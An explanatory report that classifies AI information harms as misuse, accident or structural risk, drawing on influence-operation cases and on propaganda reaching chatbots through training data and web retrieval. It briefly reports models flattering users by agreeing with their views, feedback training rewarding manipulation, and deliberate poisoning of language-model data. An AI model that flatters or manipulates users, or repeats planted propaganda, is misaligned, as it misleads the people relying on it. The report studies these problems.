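# Sorting AI information harms into misuse, accident and structural risk

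## What misuse, accident and structural risk mean

Researchers and governments often sort the risks of artificial intelligence into three categories by how the harm comes about. Misuse means that someone uses an AI system unethically or to do harm. Accident means harm from a system that behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Structural risk means harm that arises from incentives and surroundings, and that would remain much the same even if any one person or company behaved differently.

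*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count by the research group MIT FutureTech of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk. The division into misuse, accident and structural risk has lasted partly because each category points to a remedy: stopping the culprit, repairing the system, or changing the rules under which everybody operates. But the people who devised it mostly had drones, car crashes and nuclear deterrence in mind, and harm to what people know and believe is harder to classify. Someone can end up with the same false belief because a propagandist planted it, because a chatbot made an error, or because nobody around them checks anything any more.

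### Information harm and the parties to it

Information harm is damage to what people know or believe, to their ability to judge claims, or to the shared sources they rely on. A voter is harmed by believing an invented quotation, and a student is harmed by relying on a chatbot to check arguments for so long that she no longer spots weak ones. When machine-written errors fill an online encyclopedia, they harm everyone who consults it, including people who have never used a chatbot.

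Some writers define the term more narrowly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks, uses "misinformation harms" for harms that arise when a system assigns high probabilities to false or poor-quality information, and it has a separate category, malicious use, for people who set out to cause harm. A lie that a propagandist generates with a chatbot would count as malicious use, even though its readers end up just as misinformed. The broader definition leaves the cause open, which is necessary if the aim is to sort harms by cause.

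Three parties recur in these cases. The developer is the organisation that trains a model, including in post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model answers. The deployer builds the model into a product or service and sets its standing instructions, usually through a system prompt, which the model receives before the user types anything. Developers write system prompts too. The user is the person or group that talks to the finished system or generates content with it. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and also runs ChatGPT. A newspaper that licenses another company's model for a question-answering assistant on its site is only a deployer.

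### How a pair of categories became three

The categories of accident and misuse came before structural risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective function, the quantity that a system learns to maximise. The paper was a deliberate move away from superintelligence and towards practical engineering faults. Two years later, Miles Brundage and colleagues published a long report on the malicious use of AI, which became a standard reference on misuse.

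In February 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, political scientists who worked on AI governance, described the division of AI risks into misuse and accident as a prevailing approach and criticized it. Their article, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), appeared on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. They defined misuse as any unethical use of AI, with malicious use as the clearest case. Accidents involve harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and their typical example was a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Their example of misuse included an information harm, the use of deepfakes (realistic but synthetic pictures and recordings) to disrupt politics.

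They objected that the misuse and accident categories both focus on the last step in the causal chain leading to a harm. An analyst who thinks in these terms looks for the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong, and recommends measures aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools, and punishment. The causal chain is often much longer, and there may be better places to intervene.

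Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with railways. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended, and nobody needed to misuse them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example is better for showing what a structural cause would look like than for proving that one operated in 1914.

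They then asked two questions about any AI risk. The first is whether AI changes the circumstances in which people decide, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to take risks. Of the several checks they suggested for such changes, two bear directly on information: whether a technology "lead[s] to greater uncertainty or misunderstanding", and whether it creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm. The second question is whether existing incentives shape how people build and run AI, including in cases that look at first like plain accidents.

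Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that they would have faced the same pressure.

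The misuse and accident views both assume that changing one agent's behaviour would substantially reduce the chance of harm. Analysts who think about misuse ask how to change a malicious individual's motives or access, and those who think about accidents ask how to make an engineer more careful or competent. The structural view assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk basically the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

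That comparison yields the single-actor test. A case passes if one identifiable actor could have prevented most of the harm by behaving differently. Otherwise, it is a candidate for structural risk.

The single-actor test can give different results for the same event, as the Uber crash shows. If the engineers had left the brake on, the pedestrian would probably have lived, so the crash passes. But a different choice by those engineers may well not have changed the general level of risk from test cars in a competitive industry, since other engineers under the same pressure could make the same choice. The result also depends on who counts as one actor. Uber is one actor, just as an engineer is, and it could have removed the internal pressure by its own decision, though not the pressure from the market. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) claims that AI companies may drift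 towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through ordinary organisational dynamics, and can complete every safety process while they do so. That explanation is structural if the actors are the employees, but the same failure passes the test if the company counts as the actor.

Later work has also used the third category, structural risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side and refers readers to Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from published documents, suggests that writers on AI risk often describe harms that fit neither the textbook pattern of misuse nor that of accident. It codes each risk by who or what causes it, whether intentionally, and when. Textbook misuse, in which a human causes harm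 on purpose after a system's release, accounts for 18% of the entries. The textbook accident, in which an AI system causes harm unintentionally after release, accounts for 14%. On intent alone, the repository marks 35% of risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as "other". These figures are shares of the risks people have written about and don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

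### Definitions now in use

The meanings of the three terms have changed since 2019. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the most elaborate recent version, which has four areas of risk. Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 article, is also a co-author of this paper.

In this scheme, misuse happens when a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Accidents include misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing that harm would follow. Structural risks arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

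Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusual sense. They count a system as knowing something if the reason for its harmful output is intrinsic, meaning that it lies inside the system or its training and one could in principle find it by examining the model. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In an experiment they cite, users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it, and the model's verdict agreed with the user's 80% of the time. A likely reason is that human raters gave better marks during training to answers that matched their own views. Because that reason lies in training, sycophancy counts as misalignment even if nothing in the model resembles a plan to flatter. If the reason is extrinsic, meaning that it lies in the outside world, the harm counts as a mistake, as when a chatbot jokes about death without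 knowing that the user is at a funeral. Shah and colleagues also classify it as a mistake when an AI system took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and recommended adding glue to pizza to hold the cheese on.

Information harms appear in all four of Shah and colleagues' areas. Misuse includes political persuasion by bad actors, misalignment includes sycophancy, mistakes include the advice to put glue on pizza, and structural risks include the difficulty of knowing what to trust when most information is AI-generated. Shah and colleagues say the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They grouped risks by what a developer could do about them, because defending against a hostile user calls for different tools from defending against a badly trained model. They were also concerned with harm on a scale that could significantly damage humanity, and they left mistakes and structural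 risks outside the paper's scope. The definitions are meant to apply to AI harms in general, but they were not designed for cases such as a newspaper reader being misled.

The paper's definition of structural risk also varies. The version above is a counterfactual, close to the 2019 one. The overview figure defines structural harms as those where "no single agent is at fault". A later passage adds that the cause extends over enough time for people to counteract it in principle, whereas a mistake comes from a short run of outputs. These definitions do not always cover the same cases. For example, a company might not be to blame for a harm that only it could have prevented, and a single party can be at fault for a harm that develops slowly.

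A larger gap concerns the developer's own conduct. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to favour the owner's politics without disclosing it. No user has acted against the developer's wishes, so there is no misuse. The system does what its developer wanted, so there is no misalignment or mistake. The harm is hardly structural either, because one person's change of mind would have prevented it. The case falls outside all four areas, and a scheme that uses the developer's intent as its baseline will always miss such cases.

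Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, avoid it by defining misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", regardless of who uses it. Their examples include authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance, as well as propagandists and fraudsters. Developers can also commit misuse under this definition, but it excludes incompetent use. It also depends on the word "harmful", which Anderljung and Hazell concede is value-laden. They call misuse "an undeniably contentious and political concept" and keep to cases that most people would recognise. Much of the argument about political slant concerns cases without that agreement. The owner of the chatbot in the last paragraph, for example, would most likely say, and believe, that he was correcting a bias.

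The 2019 article's definition of misuse is the broadest of the three because it covers unethical use with or without malice. Whether a case counts as misuse can therefore depend on which definition a writer uses. Below, "misuse" means use of an AI system by someone who intends harm or acts unethically. If a case is misuse under some definitions but not others, that is useful to know.

### A box or a way of looking

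There is a deeper disagreement about what "structural" refers to. Shah and colleagues treat it as one of four risk areas, while allowing for overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote and that draws heavily on a talk by Zwetsloot, treats it as a perspective one can take on any risk. Taking this perspective means asking which incentives make people, including competent and well-intentioned people, more likely to act in ways that end in harm.

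On this view, the Uber crash can be partly an accident and still have structural causes. Similarly, in the post's example of information harm, researchers and companies gain reputation by publishing language models, the models spread, and someone uses one to produce misinformation in bulk. This is misuse because that person has ill intent, but the incentives to publish made the misuse likely. The post also describes how misuse can affect structural conditions. Language models make mass misinformation cheaper, which gives bad actors more reason to produce it. People then find it harder to trust what they read, which could hamper a coordinated response to a later crisis unrelated to AI. The post gives vaccine and mask hesitancy during Covid-19 as a plausible precedent.

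If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. It still makes sense to ask how much incentives explain a particular harm, or how much would change if the incentives were different. A writer may reserve the name "structural risk" for cases where incentives matter most, but according to the post, such a category has vague edges. In a later comment under the post, someone who was apparently one of its writers went further and called sorting harms into categories mostly an unnecessary abstraction, because harm may come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a mixture.

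Plenty of practical work does need separate categories, though. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a language model sorts descriptions of risks into seven areas, and its instructions require one area for each, "without overlap". Two of the areas are "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors & misuse". A false news story that a propagandist generated with a chatbot fits both, but the classifier can record only one. Single labels make risks easy to count, but here the label leaves out either the falsehood or the malicious use.

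The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. It sorts risks under three headings of its own. Malicious use covers actors who deliberately use AI to cause harm, and malfunctions covers systems that fail or behave unexpectedly. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Bengio and colleagues also note that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

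Bengio and colleagues place "influence and manipulation" under malicious use. But they open that section by noting that while some malicious actors set out to manipulate people, "other harms, such as dependence on AI, occur unintentionally". Several of the mechanisms it describes involve no malicious actor. Companies that tune companion chatbots to hold users' attention can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs, and training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating the person it talks to. They acknowledge the mismatch, writing that the section is mainly about misuse but that much of its evidence is relevant elsewhere. They list fabricated information under malfunctions, and the weakening of critical thinking through reliance on AI under systemic risks, so harms to people's beliefs and judgement are spread across all three headings. A policymaker who read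 only the section on manipulation, and relied on its placement under malicious use, could easily conclude that the way to address manipulative AI is to catch the people who use it to manipulate others.

### Degrees of fault

One problem is that the split between misuse and accident allows for only two states of mind, intending harm and not intending it, while most of the conduct that matters lies between them. The Uber engineers did not want anyone to die, but they were not simply unlucky either, and people still disagree about whether "accident" is a fair word for such cases. In the comments under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one reader suggested borrowing a finer scale from the law, with five levels running from intent through known side effect, recklessness and negligence to accident.

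The scale agrees fairly well with the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute wrote for US states to adopt. The code recognises four culpable states of mind. They run from most to least blameworthy, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, and proof of a higher one always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

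| Rung | In the *Model Penal Code* | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | "Purposely": the harm is the person's conscious object | A campaign orders false stories about a rival |
| Known side effect | "Knowingly": the person is aware that the result is practically certain | A company keeps an assistant online although it knows that the assistant misstates voting rules every day |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A company skips a test that its own staff asked for, to meet a launch date |
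| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk, and was not | A company never thinks to check the answers in its second-largest language |
| Blameless accident | No culpable state of mind | A model repeats an error that every reputable source contained at the time |

The bottom of the scale is not a separate legal category. Under the Code, a person with none of the four states of mind is not guilty, except of minor violations and of offences for which a legislature has plainly chosen to impose liability without fault. In the middle of the scale, the Code requires more for recklessness than the forum comment, which describes it as a known chance of a side effect. Under the Code, the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act. A developer who knows that its model sometimes errs, and releases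 it because the benefits are large, is not reckless for that reason alone. Negligence in the Code also requires a gross departure. New Jersey's version, in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), specifies that this is not the standard for civil cases, where ordinary carelessness is generally enough.

Lawyers have argued over the line between intent and a known side effect. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a legal text, separates the effects a person acts to bring about from the side effects she foresees, and may even welcome, but does not act to produce. English courts have had to decide how certain a side effect must be before a jury may treat it as intended. In the murder case *R v Woollin* (1998, available free on BAILII), the trial judge had asked the jury whether the defendant appreciated a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that the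 judge should have asked about a "virtual certainty".

The line between recklessness and knowledge matters more for AI products than in most criminal cases, because of scale. Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week. Suppose each of them asks one question a week and one answer in a thousand misleads. Each user then has a 0.1% chance of being misled that week, which may well be a risk worth taking, but the company can be practically certain that about 700,000 people will be misled. The same conduct can therefore be described as an ordinary risk to each user or as a known side effect of the developer's product. The choice of description matters because, under the Code, recklessness depends on whether the risk was justified and knowledge does not. Few information harms are crimes, and this report uses the Code's categories only to grade fault. Where speech is a crime,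 courts have to decide which level of fault to require. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court settled on recklessness for threats and noted that its decisions on incitement demand more.

The ladder applies to people and to organisations such as developers and deployers, because the Code's "person" can include a corporation. It doesn't apply to an AI system, even one that "knows" something in Shah and colleagues' sense. When a misaligned model misleads someone, the question is whether whoever trained or released it was at fault. The ladder doesn't apply to incentives either. They help explain why a company was reckless when it might have been careful, but they don't excuse it.

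Three questions apply to any case of information harm. The first is who intended the harm and, if nobody did, how far down the ladder each party stands. The second is whether the system behaved as its developer intended. The third is the single-actor test, in which a company can count as one actor. In the case of the glue on the pizza, "accident" fits on all three, because nobody wanted a reader to eat glue, the system was supposed to recognise a joke, and the company that ran it could have prevented most of the harm alone. The Uber crash is harder to classify. Nobody intended a death, but the emergency brake stayed off because the engineers had set it that way. Whether one actor could have removed the danger depends on whether the danger was that car on that night or the race it was part of.

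## Propaganda written with chatbots and propaganda fed to them

Propaganda is harder to classify than it looks, because the propagandist is not always the chatbot's user. A government or hired firm that wants people to believe something can hide its identity and have a chatbot write the text, which makes it the user. It can also publish text on the web for AI systems to learn from, or to find when somebody asks a question. In that case it may never open a chatbot, and the user is an ordinary person who asks about the news and gets the propagandists' version as an answer.

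### A marketing firm and its ten-word comments

OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes a covert influence operation, an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to Comm&Sense Inc, a commercial marketing company in the Philippines. The operators gave the chatbot social media posts about political events, especially about President Bongbong Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write comments on each theme in bulk, usually of ten words or fewer, in English and Taglish (a mixture of Tagalog and English). They also had it write sales pitches and statistics about the campaign, probably for their current client and any future ones.

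The thousands of comments praised Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. On TikTok, dozens of accounts posted them under videos on five channels that the operation had set up. On Facebook, they appeared under news reports by mainstream outlets. None that OpenAI found had reached ten replies, likes or shares, and most had none. The operators had written in their prompts that they wanted to flood the Facebook comment sections, and OpenAI thought they had partly succeeded at best. After the ban, they apparently tried several times to return.

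This case counts as misuse on all three questions. Somebody meant to deceive, since the comments were supposed to pass for the spontaneous views of many Filipinos. The chatbot worked normally, writing short, fluent text on request, although OpenAI bans people who use it this way. If Comm&Sense had turned the work down, this campaign would not have happened in this form.

Praise for a president is an opinion, and readers may well share it. The comments do harm by distorting readers' sense of how many people hold that opinion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a clearer example, in which Chinese operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They posted the complaints alongside links to genuine news stories. Many real Americans have the same worry, and a fact-checker might find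 nothing much false in such a post except the author's identity.

The answer to the single-actor question is also less firm than it looks, because High Five was a commercial job. OpenAI thought the people behind the data-centre posts probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. Stoic, an Israeli firm, ran one of the operations OpenAI exposed in 2024. As long as clients pay for this work, a banned firm may switch to another model, or its clients may hire another firm. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has no account to close. OpenAI notes that China's own strategy for such operations emphasises these models.

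### How far the messages travel

Researchers grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a Category 1 campaign stays within a single community or platform, while a Category 6 campaign triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. OpenAI has applied the scale to the operations it exposes.

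| Operation, and when OpenAI reported it | Who ran it | What ChatGPT mainly wrote | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations, 2024 | Groups from Russia (two), China, Iran and Israel | Posts, comments, headlines, translations | None above 2 |
| High Five, June 2025 | A marketing firm in the Philippines | Short comments and sales pitches | 2 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", June 2026 | Operators probably in China | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
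| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Operators very probably in Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low 3 |
| "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 | Operators in Iran, perhaps a firm for hire | Polished articles, pitches to editors, comments | 4 |
| "Dark Clark", October 2026 | Operators in Russia | Internal reports, some forged documents and scripts | 5 |

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's grades suggested that reach had been small, and outside researchers agreed. In 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford had predicted that language models would bring more propagandists into the business and make their output more persuasive and harder to detect. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review of documented operations for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found that production had become faster and cheaper but that the quality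 was low, with poor grammar and stiff synthetic newsreaders. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news sites, sometimes published articles with the chatbot prompts still in them. Public engagement figures suggested that few real people were paying attention. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of YouTube channels, collected 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy doubted that the engagement was organic.

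The exceptions are in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. In the Iranian operation, the operators placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen publications under the names of seven invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. ChatGPT polished the articles and drafted the pitches to editors. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also had ChatGPT write social media comments about the same war between the United States and Iran, which typically drew single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The articles and comments used the same chatbot for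 the same cause, but the articles also appeared in publications that had their own readers.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR, in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), that AI gave the Iranians prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, something a similar operation would have struggled with a few years ago. Some outlets were already easy to publish in, however. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

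The chatbot mattered less in the Russian operation. The operation's best-documented success began when operatives impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one of the events. A Polish news report followed, and then a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write up their work for their superiors, and only a minority of their requests were for forged material. They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America, where local employees did much of the research without knowing whom they worked for. OpenAI said that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

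So the rise from Category 2 to Category 5 is poor evidence that chatbots have made propaganda more effective. But the finding of small reach is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI can only report operations that use its products and that it catches, and careless operators are easier to catch. Linvill thinks the Russians' habit of writing their reports with ChatGPT helped to expose them. Operators also exaggerate. These Russians asked the chatbot to find incidents they could claim credit for, and the Iranians used a deceptive formula to measure their impact. The Breakout Scale tracks where a message went, not whether it changed anyone's mind. In experiments, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. If that is right, most of these operations lacked an audience rather than effective content.

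### Cheap fakes and the liar's dividend

Low engagement may not discourage anyone. Suppose, to take invented figures, that one post in 10,000 catches on and that each post that does is worth $100 to a client. The average post is then worth one cent. A firm that pays people ten cents per post loses money, but a firm that spends a tenth of a cent per post on a chatbot makes a profit, even though 9,999 posts in 10,000 fail. Cheaper writing therefore makes less successful campaigns profitable. This agrees with Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, who found more material, produced faster and with less polish than before.

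Fakes harm many people who never see them. The Middle East Monitor, a British site that published at least 21 of the Iranian operation's articles, told NPR that it was reviewing its submissions process and strengthening its safeguards. An honest freelance writer without contacts may now find it harder to get a first article accepted. Officials have to spend time denying false stories, and fact-checkers have to spend time checking them. Banning one operator's accounts does little to help any of these people, because the next operator can make fakes just as cheaply.

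Easily made fakes also help people who don't make any. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. A politician caught on a genuine recording can say that a computer made it. The Russian operators wrote fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and their internal reports mention attempts to spread fake leaked recordings in Bolivia. Some of their false claims circulated widely enough to prompt fact-checks and truthful official denials. If a real conversation leaks later, the recorded official can issue the same denial and point to the earlier fakes, and voters will have trouble telling the two cases apart.

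The liar's dividend fits poorly in the misuse category. A politician who calls a true recording fake is deceiving people deliberately, which is the most serious degree of fault, but he has not used an AI system. The systems that made earlier fakes may have worked perfectly, so the harm may not be an accident either. Removing any one forger would hardly help, since the politician's lie depends only on people knowing that forgery is easy. By the single-actor test, the liar's dividend is therefore a structural harm to which individual acts of misuse contribute. Its size is hard to judge from reports on influence operations, because they track posts and audiences but don't measure how often people wrongly dismiss true stories.

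### How a web page becomes an answer

Propaganda can also reach chatbots even when few people read it. The International Burke Institute was the fake think tank in OpenAI's August 2026 case. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), its website carried a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, along with academic articles to make it look respectable. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Few people read the posts that promoted the site, but a chatbot searching the web for a ranking of national sovereignty could find the index without them. OpenAI gives no example of a chatbot citing the institute, so the case only illustrates how this could happen.

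Text can get from a website into a chatbot's answer in two ways. One is through training. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Common Crawl, an open archive, has been collecting web pages for about 18 years. Other groups clean such archives, sort them by language and publish the results as datasets. Each time a phrase recurs in the data, it trains the model further to produce that phrase, even if nobody has read the pages it came from. Post-training can change how the model answers, but it doesn't simply erase what the model learned from bulk text.

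The other way propaganda gets into a chatbot's answers is through retrieval. When a user asks about current events, many chatbots first run a web search. The system gives the model the text of a handful of pages along with the question, and the model bases its answer on them, often with links. A false story can reach a user this way soon after someone publishes it. It is easier to trace than a falsehood learned in training, which has no link, and a deployer can block the site that day. Removing a falsehood learned in training may require retraining the model.

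The best evidence on propaganda in training data concerns Chinese state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces state media from web data to chatbots' answers in six linked studies. In the first, the researchers searched CulturaX, an open dataset of web text, for official material. They broke every Chinese-language document into words and listed each run of five consecutive words (the method is explained in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, on the project's website). They did the same for two collections of official text, one of news articles that the state had scripted and one of articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app of the Chinese Communist Party. They then measured how similar the lists were using cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are vectors of the counts of five-word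 runs in two texts, their cosine similarity is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 0 when the texts share no runs and 1 when they contain the same runs in the same proportions.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the dataset. That is about 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times the share from Baidu, a Chinese search company that also runs a popular encyclopedia. The method compares wording, not web addresses, so it can also catch official text that other sites have copied. A developer who only blocked state-media websites would miss those copies.

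Waight and colleagues then ran pretraining experiments, in which researchers control what a model learns from, and audited commercial models. According to the paper's abstract, the models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers also compared models' answers in the local languages of 37 countries, and found a stronger pro-government lean in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The audits alone can't prove that state media caused the lean, because commercial developers don't disclose their training data, and Chinese and English writing may differ in other ways that affect a model. The experiments and the dataset search make state media the likelier explanation.

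The audits date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this technology. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since tested whether newer models can complete phrases from state media when given the first half. The newer models did so at substantially higher rates than models from the paper's period. This shows that official wording is still getting into models, though a model can complete a slogan without endorsing it.

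### The Pravda network and the argument about gaps

Chinese officials wrote most of this material for human readers. The Pravda network, by contrast, is the best-known suspected attempt to feed propaganda to chatbots. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, describes it as a coordinated system of over 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages.

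In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited leading chatbots for false claims that the network had spread, and warned that these claims were getting into answers. A study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated such claims far less often. It argued that chatbots drew on the network more because little else was available on some topics, which researchers call data voids, than because the network had succeeded in manipulating them.

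Part of the difference could come from the questions, since someone who asks only about stories the network has invented should expect a higher rate than someone who asks about the war in Ukraine in general. Chatbots also get news questions wrong for reasons unrelated to propaganda. But the disagreement about causes matters more, because the two explanations imply different patterns. If volume is the cause, the network's claims should turn up even on subjects that reputable outlets cover heavily, and more pages should mean more repetition. If gaps in credible coverage are the cause, the claims should cluster around obscure stories and fade once a credible outlet has reported on or debunked them.

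The research on state media suggests that the two explanations overlap. A government that controls its press fills the web with its own account and also stops other people from publishing theirs. The paper on TildeOpen argues that Russian-language pages on certain topics mostly reflect a single official view because the law suppresses the alternatives, not because society has reached a consensus. A model trained on those pages sees the propaganda and few competing accounts, and the same government is responsible for both. The Pravda network can add pages in French or German, but it can't stop French and German newspapers from reporting. It therefore probably has less effect in languages with a free and busy press, and more in small languages and on neglected subjects. This is an inference from the two lines of research, and neither study tested it directly.

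Propaganda written with chatbots can also be fed to them. CopyCop uses language models to rewrite mainstream articles, and it set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Falsos Amigos, a network very probably based in China, used AI to summarise articles from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, and translate them into English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Later models may learn from the pages that both networks publish, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy list the poisoning of language models among the long-term consequences of such campaigns.

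### Classifying planted propaganda

Planted propaganda is harder to classify than High Five, first because intent is harder to establish. The operators of the Pravda network presumably mean to mislead anyone who believes their stories, but the argument over the audits leaves open whether they also mean to mislead through chatbots. In the Chinese case, the influence on foreign models may have begun as an accident. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told Princeton SPIA (2026), his university's school of public affairs, that states' efforts to shape discourse can "sometimes unintentionally" influence models they don't control. Now that the effect is public knowledge, a government that carries on is closer to accepting a known side effect, and Waight and colleagues warn that states have a growing incentive to seek it. The same articles can therefore move up the fault ladder as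 a government's knowledge and intent change.

Whether planting text for chatbots to repeat is misuse depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues require a user who intends harm, but the user here asked an honest question. Anderljung and Hazell's broader definition could cover a propagandist who deliberately gets someone else's chatbot to spread propaganda. It would leave out state media that ended up in the training data without anyone planning it.

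The second question is whether the system behaved as its developer intended. The developer wanted true answers and got a false one, so for the developer this is an accident. Yet the retrieval system worked as designed, finding pages that matched the question and summarising them faithfully. Shah and colleagues' scheme would seem to split the case further, even though a reader could get the same false sentence from the same propagandist either way. It would be misalignment if the model learned the false story in training, and a mistake if the model found the story in a search result.

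Under the single-actor test, the Pravda network's fabrications would not exist if its operators had not published them, but the gap would remain for the next propagandist to use. A developer could prevent much of the harm in its own product, but not in anyone else's. Each party can therefore influence the outcome, but none fully controls it.

Treating the problem as misuse mainly means trying to stop the propagandist, through exposure, sanctions and blocked websites. Latvia's media regulator, for example, has restricted access to domains linked to Russian state media, in decisions that the TildeOpen paper describes as binding across the European Union. Developers would be expected to refuse propagandists' requests and ban their accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone associated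 with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Publishers would be expected to check who their contributors are. These measures suit cases like High Five. They do much less about planted text, because the propagandist makes no request that a chatbot could refuse and may have no account to ban.

If the problem is an accident, most of the work falls to developers and deployers. They can filter training data, rank sources by reliability, and have the chatbot disclose when it finds little trustworthy reporting. They treat the propagandist as a hazard to design around, as an airline treats bad weather, and publishers have little to do beyond correcting their own errors. Tilde's developers, for example, filtered their model's Russian data for state propaganda, partly by topic. Filtering by topic can remove the few independent accounts along with the official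 ones, leaving the model with less information about the subjects on which its users most need help. It also requires the developer to decide whose propaganda counts, though this differs from deliberately building a government's censorship into a model.

Treating the problem as structural means assuming that any propagandist who is stopped will be replaced, so the work of fixing it would fall to publishers and to whoever pays for journalism in small languages and on neglected subjects. A fact-check that is free to read and in the right language can reach chatbots as well as readers. But a newspaper that blocks AI companies' crawlers to protect its income leaves a larger share of the available text to sites whose owners want them crawled. Developers could give publishers a reason to allow crawling by paying for access. They could also publish what their models learn from, so that outsiders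 could look for state media in commercial training data, as Waight and colleagues did in CulturaX.

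## A flattering ChatGPT update and wrong answers about the news

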